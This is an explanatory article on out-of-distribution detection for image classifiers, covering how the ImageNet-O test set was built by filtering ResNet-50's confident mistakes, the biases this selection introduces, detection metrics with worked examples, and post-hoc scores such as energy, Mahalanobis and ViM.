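# Confident predictions on unfamiliar classes: ImageNet-O and out-of-distribution detection

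## Classifiers, unfamiliar classes and how detection is measured

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every photograph to one of them. A classifier that has learned only cats, dogs and horses will therefore label a photograph of a teapot as a cat, a dog or a horse. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying photographs that belong to none of the learned classes, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the picture to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

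*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an image as in-distribution (ID) if it shows an object from a listed class, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none, not even in the background. Other researchers define the terms differently. Much of the research concerns classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One test for them is ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of unlisted classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected these photographs because a standard classifier gave them wrong labels with high confidence, meaning that it assigned a high probability to its answer.

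### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number for each class, the logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. With 1,000 classes and logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

The division makes the probabilities of the thousand listed classes add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

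Suppose the cat, dog and horse classifier assigns a photograph of a cat logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Now suppose it assigns the teapot logits of −3, −4 and −5, which is weak evidence for all three animals. Softmax returns the same 67%, 24% and 9%, because its output depends only on the differences between the logits.

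A softmax classifier always gives an answer, though not necessarily a confident one. Given an image of a teapot, a classifier with 1,000 classes could in principle assign each of them a probability of 0.1%. That would require nearly equal logits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that such flat outputs are uncommon. They attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal. If 999 classes have equal logits and the remaining class has a logit 7 higher, that class receives 52% of the probability. If its logit is 10 higher, it receives 96%.

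A classifier could be given a 1,001st class for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such reject classes were fairly common before neural networks, but a network needs examples of "everything else" to learn one, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) objects that the possible examples are endless. Most detection methods therefore keep the original classes and look for signs that an image is unfamiliar in the classifier's outputs or internal workings.

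### The ImageNet collections

ImageNet, which dates from 2009, takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, ImageNet's builders searched the web for variations of each class's keywords, and people then checked that the pictures matched the class's definition.

Most ImageNet classifiers learn from ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and surroundings such as lakesides. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) dates the subset to 2012 and reports over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly object recognition contest that used the dataset. The contest began in 2010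 and drew more than fifty institutions. In OOD research, the validation images usually serve as the familiar images.

ImageNet-21K is the larger collection, with about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. Some authors call it ImageNet-22K. Removing the ImageNet-1K classes leaves photographs that were gathered by the same procedure but have labels outside ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ImageNet-O from these photographs because they wanted the objects to change while the general character of the photographs stayed the same. A photograph with such a label can still contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class, which later became a serious problem for several test sets.

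### Kinds of unfamiliar image

OOD detection is closely related to open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label images from known classes correctly and reject images from unknown ones. Open-set researchers usually split a single dataset. They might train a classifier on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and hold back the other four. If trucks are among those four, the classifier should reject a photograph of a truck. OOD researchers more often treat one whole dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues regard this as a difference of custom, since both groups are trying to detect new classes, although open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's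 tests and found that those which did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, so there is little reason to keep the two literatures separate.

A photograph of a new class is one way an image can differ from the training data. Researchers call this a semantic shift, as when an animal classifier receives a photograph of a car. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the look of the images changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a good classifier should still label as a dog. Under the definition above, this photograph is still in-distribution. Yang and colleagues allow that a system might reasonably reject such images too in high-risk uses such as medical imaging.

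Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of images X, but not P(Y|X), the probability of each class Y for a given image. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) the same. This rarely happens with photographs, because a picture of a new kind of object is also a new kind of picture. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat a change in the classes as one that also changes P(X). Many test sets mix the two shifts further. When researchers test an ImageNet classifier on photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, both the subject and the look of the pictures change, so a detector that flags them may be reacting to either.

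Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely an image from outside the known classes resembles those classes. ImageNet-1K includes the triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, so a picture of a T. rex is near-OOD for an ImageNet-1K classifier. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface is far-OOD. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the testing framework that Zhang and colleagues later extended, near-OOD sets differ from the known data only by semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift.

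That scheme is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied. Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to decide which other classes are near them, so they ran the detectors and grouped the test sets by how difficult they were. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping. Detectors' worse results on "near-OOD" images for ImageNet therefore follow partly from how the test sets were grouped, and are weak evidence that resemblance causes the difficulty.

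### A detection score and three measures of it

A detector computes a score for each image, accepts the image as in-distribution if the score reaches a threshold, and flags it otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), max p(k), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. For the cat with logits of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.67. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline, and researchers still compare newer scores against it. A detector that uses MSP is called post-hoc because it needs no retraining or other change to the classifier.

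To see how researchers grade a score, take an invented test of 24 images with these MSP values:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 in-distribution | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50, 0.30 |
| 4 OOD | 0.93, 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. Here that means 19 of 20, which puts the threshold at 0.50. Two of the four OOD images, with scores of 0.93 and 0.65, also pass, so FPR95 is 50%. Lower is better. The threshold can be at a level that few people would call confident. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, it was an MSP of 38% for two ImageNet classifiers of quite different design.

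AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image. The table's 20 in-distribution images and 4 OOD images form 80 such pairs. Of the in-distribution images, 6 score higher than the OOD image at 0.93, 17 score higher than the one at 0.65, 19 score higher than the one at 0.40, and all 20 score higher than the one at 0.20. So 62 of the 80 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 77.5%. Uninformative scores would give 50%.

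AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a person checks the images in order, starting from the lowest score. Recall is the share of all the OOD images found so far, and precision is the share of the checked images that are OOD. The four OOD images are in positions 1, 3, 6 and 18, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/6 and 4/18. Averaging these four values is a common way to compute the area, and it gives 60%.

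This calculation treats the OOD images as the "positives", the class to be detected. If the in-distribution images are the positives instead and the ranking is reversed, the same scores give an AUPR of 94%. Yang and colleagues note that both versions are in use. An AUPR figure means little unless the reader knows which version it is. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores are reversed.

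FPR95 also depends on which images count as positives. The version above counts in-distribution images as positives, as do Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a recent test set for ImageNet classifiers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the invented test, the detector would have to catch all four OOD images, the highest of which scores 0.93, and would also flag 14 of the 20 familiar images. This gives an FPR95 of 70%, compared with 50% under the version above.

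The ImageNet-O paper reports AUPR with OOD images as the positive class. For FPR95, the positive class is usually the in-distribution images, so readers comparing the two need to account for this difference.

AUPR also depends on the mix of images. If the scores carry no information, the person checking images sees them in random order, and at every stage the share of OOD images among those checked is, on average, their share of the whole test. Precision therefore stays close to that share, and so does AUPR, which would be about 16.7% with 4 OOD images in 24. The ImageNet-O test has the same proportions, since Hendrycks and colleagues set its 2,000 images against 10,000 validation images, 50 from each of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. An AUPR of 20% on ImageNet-O is thus only a little better than guessing, while an AUROC of 20% would be far worse.

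If the invented test had five copies of every in-distribution image, FPR95 would still be 50% and AUROC 77.5%, since neither depends on how many images of each kind there are. Chance AUPR would fall to 4 in 104, or 3.8%, and the same detector's AUPR would fall from 60% to 38%. Some researchers consider this sensitivity a merit, because unfamiliar inputs may be rare in practice, and an alarm is more likely to be false when familiar inputs far outnumber them. However, AUPR figures are not comparable between tests with different proportions of unfamiliar images.

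### The first tests of the maximum softmax probability

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 conference paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or private datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public ones. They trained a classifier on one dataset, fed it inputs from another, and measured how well MSP separated the two. They did this for images, text and speech. Some of their results follow, with the average top probability the classifier gave to the unfamiliar inputs.

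| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Average top probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes) | photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | random (Gaussian) noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |
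| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 65% | 75% |
| newspaper text | weblog text | 93% | 61% |

The row for noise illustrates the paper's main lesson, that a classifier's probabilities can be misleadingly high and still help rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. A digit classifier given pure static named a digit with 91% probability on average, so the probability is useless as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. But real digits usually received even higher probabilities, which was enough for an AUROC of 90%.

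The newsgroup test shows how much better a result can look depending on which class is treated as positive. With familiar documents as positives, AUPR was 92%, against a chance level of 84%. With unfamiliar documents as positives, it was 45%, against a chance level of 16%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to detect a classifier's mistakes on familiar classes, and it worked about as well, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. A low score can therefore come from an unfamiliar object, such as a teapot, or from a familiar one that is hard to classify, such as a cat that looks like a dog.

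Hendrycks and Gimpel did not present MSP as a solution. In the same paper they trained an additional network module to separate clean inputs from artificially distorted ones, and it raised the average AUROC on a set of speech tests from 80% to 97%. Detection also appears to be harder when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. The lowest figure in the table, 61%, is for weblogs, which they describe as unusually close to the newspaper text the system had learned from. None of their image tests used such similar data. They paired digits with letters and noise, and photographs of objects with photographs of scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues later objected to the common practice of using unrelated datasets as stand-ins for anomalies, because a detector could pick out some of them from local image statistics without recognising any object.

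## ImageNet-O: photographs selected to fool a classifier

Before ImageNet-O, researchers usually tested detectors for ImageNet classifiers on images from unrelated sources, such as close-ups of textures, photographs of scenes, and computer-generated blobs or noise. Hendrycks and colleagues considered these tests too easy, since a detector could pass some of them without recognising any object. For ImageNet-O, they wanted the hardest examples among ordinary photographs of objects outside the classifiers' classes.

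Later measurements support the complaint about textures better than the one about scenes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detection scores on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and reported the best result for each test set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the classifier accepted 33.7% of the texture images, 64.9% of the scenes from Places and 69.2% of ImageNet-O. The Places figure is too high because many Places photographs contain objects from ImageNet-1K classes.

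### Construction

Hendrycks and colleagues began with ImageNet-21K and deleted the images of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They ran a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the remaining photographs and kept those it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear images from these by hand. The paper gives no number for "high confidence".

This is a form of adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the natural, unmodified images on which a chosen model fails. Most research on adversarial examples is instead about images that someone has altered, often with very small changes to the pixels.

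The filter keeps only unfamiliar images to which ResNet-50 gives a high top probability. A detector that uses the same model's top probability (the maximum softmax probability, or MSP) would therefore accept most of ImageNet-O as familiar at any ordinary threshold.

Two of the paper's examples come from the ImageNet-21K classes "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun, and "verdigris", the green crust that forms on copper. ImageNet-1K has no class for either, so a good classifier should give every ImageNet-1K class a low probability. ResNet-50 instead gave a high probability to a wrong class. ImageNet-O also contains T. rex, where a mistake is easy to understand because it resembles the ImageNet-1K class triceratops, but verdigris has no obvious lookalike in ImageNet-1K.

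Graduate students did the manual work over several months. Photographs often contain several objects, so the students memorised the class names to recognise any listed object beside the unlisted one. Later inspections found some that they had missed.

The paper gives no count of how many photographs passed the confidence filter for ImageNet-O, but it does give counts for the dragonflies in ImageNet-A, a companion set of 7,500 photographs of *listed* objects that ResNet-50 labels wrongly. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs and discarded any for which their ResNet-50 classifiers labelled one or more of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. This left 8,925 photographs, or 11%. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of those by hand.

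The familiar classes in the ImageNet-O test are 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, chosen to cover most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories. Sixteen are animals, including the goldfish, armadillo and triceratops. Most of the others are manufactured objects and foods, such as the accordion, traffic light and bagel.

Chance-level AUPR on this test is 2,000 / 12,000, or about 16.67%, but a classifier can score lower. If it gave every ImageNet-O photograph a higher top probability than every familiar one, its AUPR would be about 8.8%. A result near 16.67% means that confidence is almost useless for finding the unfamiliar photographs, and a lower result means that confidence tends to mislead.

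### Results on other classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers that had not been used to select the photographs. The table shows some of their results, with MSP as the detection score.

| Classifier | Type | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 15.2% |
| AlexNet | convolutional | 15.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 16.2% |
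| *chance* | | *16.7%* |
| DeiT-tiny | Transformer | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | convolutional | 20.5% |
| DeiT-small | Transformer | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | convolutional | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 24.8% |

These figures are for classifiers from 2020 or earlier, with predictions limited to the 200 classes. Leaving out the other 800 changes the softmax probabilities and the set of familiar images, so the figures are not comparable with later results for all 1,000 classes.

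The photographs selected with ResNet-50 were difficult for every classifier in the table, including both weaker and stronger ones. Researchers in language processing had filtered their test sets in similar ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a case in which the errors of BERT, a language model, did not reliably carry over to the weaker GPT-1. However, filters for language tests usually remove only the easiest examples, while the filter for ImageNet-O kept only the hardest.

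DeiT also did poorly on these photographs. It is a vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another, without using convolutions, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. All these classifiers learned from ImageNet-1K, so the cause may lie in the training images or in the training method. Part of the effect may also come from ImageNet-O photographs that do contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Any competent classifier should recognise such an object with high confidence, and this would be wrongly counted as a failure.

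Larger networks did better. AUPR rose from 15.2% to 18.0% between the smallest and largest ResNets, and from 17.4% to 24.8% between the smallest and largest versions of DeiT. Res2Net-152, which replaces the building blocks of a ResNet with a newer kind, scored almost six points higher than the plain ResNet-152. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, a mechanism that had won the last ImageNet contest in 2017, raised ResNet-152 only from 18.0% to 18.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that other detection scores made no substantial difference and that training on the larger ImageNet-21K brought a moderate gain.

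"Natural Adversarial Examples" concluded that better architectures were a promising way forward. Even so, DeiT-base scored only eight percentage points above chance on a scale that runs to 100%.

### How the choice of model affects the results

Selecting images by one model's mistakes makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 photographs of unlisted objects. Classifiers A and B are each highly confident about 5,000 of them, and 2,000 photographs appear in both groups. If a researcher builds a test from A's 5,000 mistakes, A will be overconfident on 100% of the test and B on 40%.

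B's error rate on the test is 40%, eight times its 5% rate on the whole collection, which is evidence of a real weakness that the two classifiers share. But the test makes A look far worse than B, although both make equally many mistakes on the whole collection. Nobody could work out the 5% rate from the test either.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), a study of 525 ImageNet classifiers, describes ImageNet-O as "strongly biased" because its makers designed it to fool ResNet-50. The paper argues that success or failure on ImageNet-O does not reflect a model's true ability to detect new classes.

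The near-chance result for ResNet-50 is thus partly due to how the images were selected, though how much is hard to determine. The 16.2% in the table appears to come from a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch as a baseline, not from the copy used for filtering. The two would have the same architecture and training images but different random starting points, so they would share many but not all mistakes. ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 also scored slightly lower than ResNet-50, which would be surprising if the selection had lowered only ResNet-50's score. The bias is a greater problem for comparisons with stronger models. Part of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-base may exist because DeiT-base makes different mistakes rather than fewer.

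In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in a controlled way on language tasks. They used a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal features that a chosen model computes for each example, using a different random portion of the data for each classifier. AFLite removes the examples that most of these classifiers label correctly, then repeats the process on the rest. They filtered the test data for four English-language tasks with each of 18 models, and tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

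Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for all models. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The model used as the filter was usually affected most. Almost all the models fell several places in the ranking on a test filtered with their own features, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, so a ranking on a filtered test depends a good deal on the filter.

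Phang and colleagues also found that the filters kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. A photograph with a questionable label could likewise pass the ImageNet-O filter more easily than one with a clear label, because a confident "mistake" about it may be correct. The effects probably run in the same direction for ImageNet-O, but their sizes do not transfer, because the experiments used text and AFLite removes easy examples, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest.

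The model used to filter a dataset doesn't always rank lower than other models on the images that remain. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to ImageNet, using features from the classifier EfficientNet-B7. That classifier's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, but it remained the most accurate of those tested. According to the same paper, filtering can also remove examples that are genuinely easy. This weakens one of Hendrycks and colleagues' reasons for filtering, which is to remove images that a classifier gets right through a shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the green pasture around it. A filter based on a model's success is just as likely to remove an image of a cow that the model recognised by the animal's shape.

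More recent results are consistent with ImageNet-O being biased against ResNet-50. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on ImageNet-O and ten other large test sets, using all 1,000 classes and the best of the 21 scores in each case. ImageNet-O was the second hardest of the eleven sets for ResNet-50, but between fifth and seventh hardest for the other seven classifiers. EVA02-L, which has about twelve times as many parameters as ResNet-50, accepted 18.0% of the ImageNet-O photographs, compared with 69.2% for ResNet-50.

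However, EVA02-L and four of the others had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-O photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against this because it makes the test trivial. The remaining two classifiers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, did not learn from ImageNet-21K's labels, and ImageNet-O was only the fifth hardest set for each. Their results are better evidence of a bias, although both networks are also far larger than ResNet-50 and learned from many more images.

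None of these results measures how often classifiers make confident mistakes in ordinary use, which would require photographs that nobody had chosen for their difficulty. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenImage-O, a set of 17,632 photographs of unlisted objects. The researchers selected these image by image from pictures that others had gathered from Flickr without a list of class names, so the variety of subjects is closer to what people actually photograph. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, ResNet-50 accepted 44.9% of OpenImage-O, a much lower share than for ImageNet-O. This figure is still not an estimate for any real system, because the users of a plant identification app, for example, would upload quite different pictures from those on Flickr.

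### The same method applied to object detectors

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a similar selection for object detectors. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. It can also draw no box, an option an ordinary classifier lacks, so one might expect it to ignore unfamiliar objects.

The detectors in the study had learned the 80 classes of MSCOCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Lau and colleagues ran one of them, EfficientDet-D7, on photographs from OpenImages, which has about 1.9 million training images and 600 classes. They looked for two kinds of error with a confidence above 0.8: boxes drawn where the annotators had marked no object, and boxes that matched a marked object but had the wrong class. A box matched if its overlap with the annotators' box was more than half of the area that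 the two boxes covered together.

They found 43,860 images with at least one apparent error. Many of these were not real errors, because OpenImages does not have a box for every object, so five people checked each case and decided by majority vote. They also removed objects that were blurred, partly hidden or shown only in a picture, such as a car on a billboard. This left 7,934 images, or 18.1% of the original set. Other annotators then marked all 9,943 objects from the 80 MSCOCO classes in these images.

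Unlike the ImageNet-O paper, the study reports enough numbers to estimate roughly how common the errors were before selection. If the detector processed all 1.9 million images, it made an apparent error with confidence above 0.8 in about 2.3% of them, and a confirmed error on a clearly visible object in about 0.4%. The true rate of confident errors probably lies between these two figures, since the checks also discarded real mistakes on blurred or hidden objects.

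Lau and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over the classes. Each class's curve is computed from the detector's boxes in order of confidence, so a false box with high confidence lowers mAP considerably. They also computed a version that does not penalise boxes around objects outside the 80 classes.

| Detector | mAP on MSCOCO | mAP on the selected images | Same, without penalty for unlisted objects |
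|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask RCNN R50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 74.5% of its mAP. Removing the penalty for unlisted objects raised its mAP from 13.6 to 26.6, which recovered about a third of the loss. The rest of the loss came from errors on listed objects, such as a car that the detector labelled as a motorcycle. The older Faster RCNN lost only 36.3%, and without the penalty it did slightly better on the selected images than on MSCOCO.

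Lau and colleagues infer from such results that recent progress on MSCOCO has not made detectors more robust. The way the images were selected may explain some of the results. EfficientDet-D7 scores four points higher than EfficientDet-D4 on MSCOCO but slightly lower on the selected images, as one would expect if the images were chosen from its own mistakes. The poor results of RetinaNet and Mask RCNN are stronger evidence, since neither model was used to select the images.

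The mistakes usually involved objects that look superficially alike. EfficientDet-D7 labelled a shark as an airplane, a coin as a clock, a moth as an umbrella and yellow petals as a bunch of bananas. Lau and colleagues attribute some of these errors to gaps in the training data. For instance, MSCOCO has no class for fish and so contains few underwater photographs. When the researchers mapped the images by visual similarity, the selected images were concentrated in regions with few MSCOCO images.

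Lau and colleagues describe the role of the background differently from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had looked through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A and concluded that classifiers often rely on an object's surroundings. For example, a hummingbird feeder could lead a classifier to predict "hummingbird", and snow could lead it to predict "shovel". They thought that some of these associations might also explain the poor results on ImageNet-O. To test whether detectors also rely on surroundings, Lau and colleagues cut out the most confidently detected object in each image and placed it on six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and a beach. The detector's confidence changed little. Detectors learn from boxes that mark where each object is, which may be why they depend less on the surroundings. The drawback is that when a detector mistakes a shark for an airplane,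 the surrounding water does not lower its confidence.

In another experiment, Lau and colleagues randomly swapped small patches within each detected box. This made the object's overall shape barely recognisable but kept its texture and small parts. Confidence fell only modestly for most classes, and the detector still labelled a scrambled shark as an airplane.

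## Comparing detection scores on the same images

Most of the ImageNet-O results so far use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is computed in several steps. The network first turns the photograph into a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers that describe the image (1,024 of them in SwinV2-B). The last layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the MSP is the largest of these.

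Both steps can lose information, because different feature vectors can give the same logits and different logits can give the same probabilities. Many other post-hoc detection scores therefore use the logits or the features directly. The formulas below use signs that make a higher value mean a more familiar image, though some papers use the opposite convention.

### Scores based on the logits

The simplest alternative to MSP is MaxLogit, the highest logit:

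MaxLogit(x) = max zₖ

The cat and the teapot in the earlier example both had an MSP of 67%. Their MaxLogit values are 2 and −3, so MaxLogit can separate them.

The energy score combines all K logits:

energy score(x) = log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy score, defined here as the log-sum-exp of the logits, is always higher than MaxLogit. The two are almost equal when one logit is far above the rest, and they differ more when several logits are close to the highest.

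Suppose a classifier knows only huskies, wolves and buses, and two images produce the following logits:

| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8, 1) | 0.73 | 9 | 9.31 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |

The first image provides strong evidence for both a husky and a wolf. The second provides weaker evidence for a husky and none for anything else. The second image is more familiar according to MSP, but the first is more familiar according to MaxLogit and energy.

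The three scores satisfy log MSP = MaxLogit − energy score. For the first image, log MSP is 9 − 9.31 = −0.31, so MSP is exp(−0.31) ≈ 0.73. MSP therefore measures how far the top logit is above the others and doesn't depend on the logits' overall level. Including that level helps detection if unfamiliar images tend to have lower logits.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for the energy score. It treats the score's exponential as proportional to p(x), the probability density of the image, so a low score would mean a rare kind of image. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit of one image raises its energy score by 10 but leaves those probabilities unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how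 well the energy score works.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* proposes ODIN, which still uses the top probability as its score but changes how the classifier computes it. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and slightly alters the pixels in the direction that raises the top probability. At a high temperature such as 1,000, the softmax is almost linear, so the top probability ranks images by the gap between the highest logit and the average logit.

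*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes LogitGap, a score based on much the same gap. It subtracts the average of the second- to Nth-highest logits from the highest. With all three classes included, the two images above have gaps of 4.5 and 5, so LogitGap and MSP rank them in the same order of familiarity. The researchers found that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes. They leave out the lowest-ranked classes, whose logits are similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, and by default keep the top 20%.

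LogitGap provably accepts no more unfamiliar images than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does when the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must be above 1,998. Ordinary MSP uses a temperature of 1, so the proof does not cover it.

### Scores based on the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class. The researcher first averages the feature vectors of the training images in each class c, which gives the class mean μ_c. A covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how the features vary around these means. The score is

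Mahalanobis(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An image 4 units from the class mean along the first feature has a distance of (4/4)² = 1. An image only 2 units away along the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, so it counts as much more unusual. The score uses the training images and their labels but not the weights of the last layer.

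The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background term. The researcher fits one more distribution to all the training images together, ignoring their classes, and computes

relative Mahalanobis(x) = Mahalanobis(x) − Mahalanobis₀(x)

where Mahalanobis₀ is the score under this single distribution. An oddity that puts an image far from the training data as a whole raises both distances and partly cancels out. What remains is mainly how well the image fits a particular class compared with ImageNet images in general. Its inventors intended it for near-OOD images.

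Both versions assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested these assumptions on several networks. In a Gaussian cloud with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all the vectors should have a similar length. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes, and they strongly affected the score. Images with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they showed a familiar object, so the detector accepted many images of unfamiliar objects.

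This may also explain why Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score sometimes failed on simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square. Images with little variation often produce weak activations inside the network and therefore short feature vectors.

The remedy in Mahalanobis++ is to divide each feature vector by its length:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Dividing each feature vector by its length turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction matters. The researcher then uses these normalised vectors to compute the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. With SwinV2, the original score failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image, where failing means accepting at least 10% of the images of that kind as familiar. Mahalanobis++, which adds the normalisation, failed on none. In a Vision Transformer whose feature lengths were already regular,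 normalising slightly raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted, from 25.7% to 28.3%.

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It compares the image's normalised feature vector with those of the training images and finds the kth closest:

KNN(x) = −‖φ̂(x) − φ̂₍ₖ₎‖

A photograph of an unlisted animal would receive a low score if fewer than k training images had similar features. The method does not use class labels, but it requires stored training features.

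### ViM and activation clipping

Wang and colleagues proposed Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), a score that combines features and logits, in the paper that introduced OpenImage-O. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM measures the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the "principal space" formed by these directions, called the residual r(x). An unfamiliar image may have a large residual even when its logits look normal.

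A network's features can change without changing its logits. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered images drastically while confining the change in the features to such directions. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier's confidence stayed the same. A score that uses only the logits could not detect such a change.

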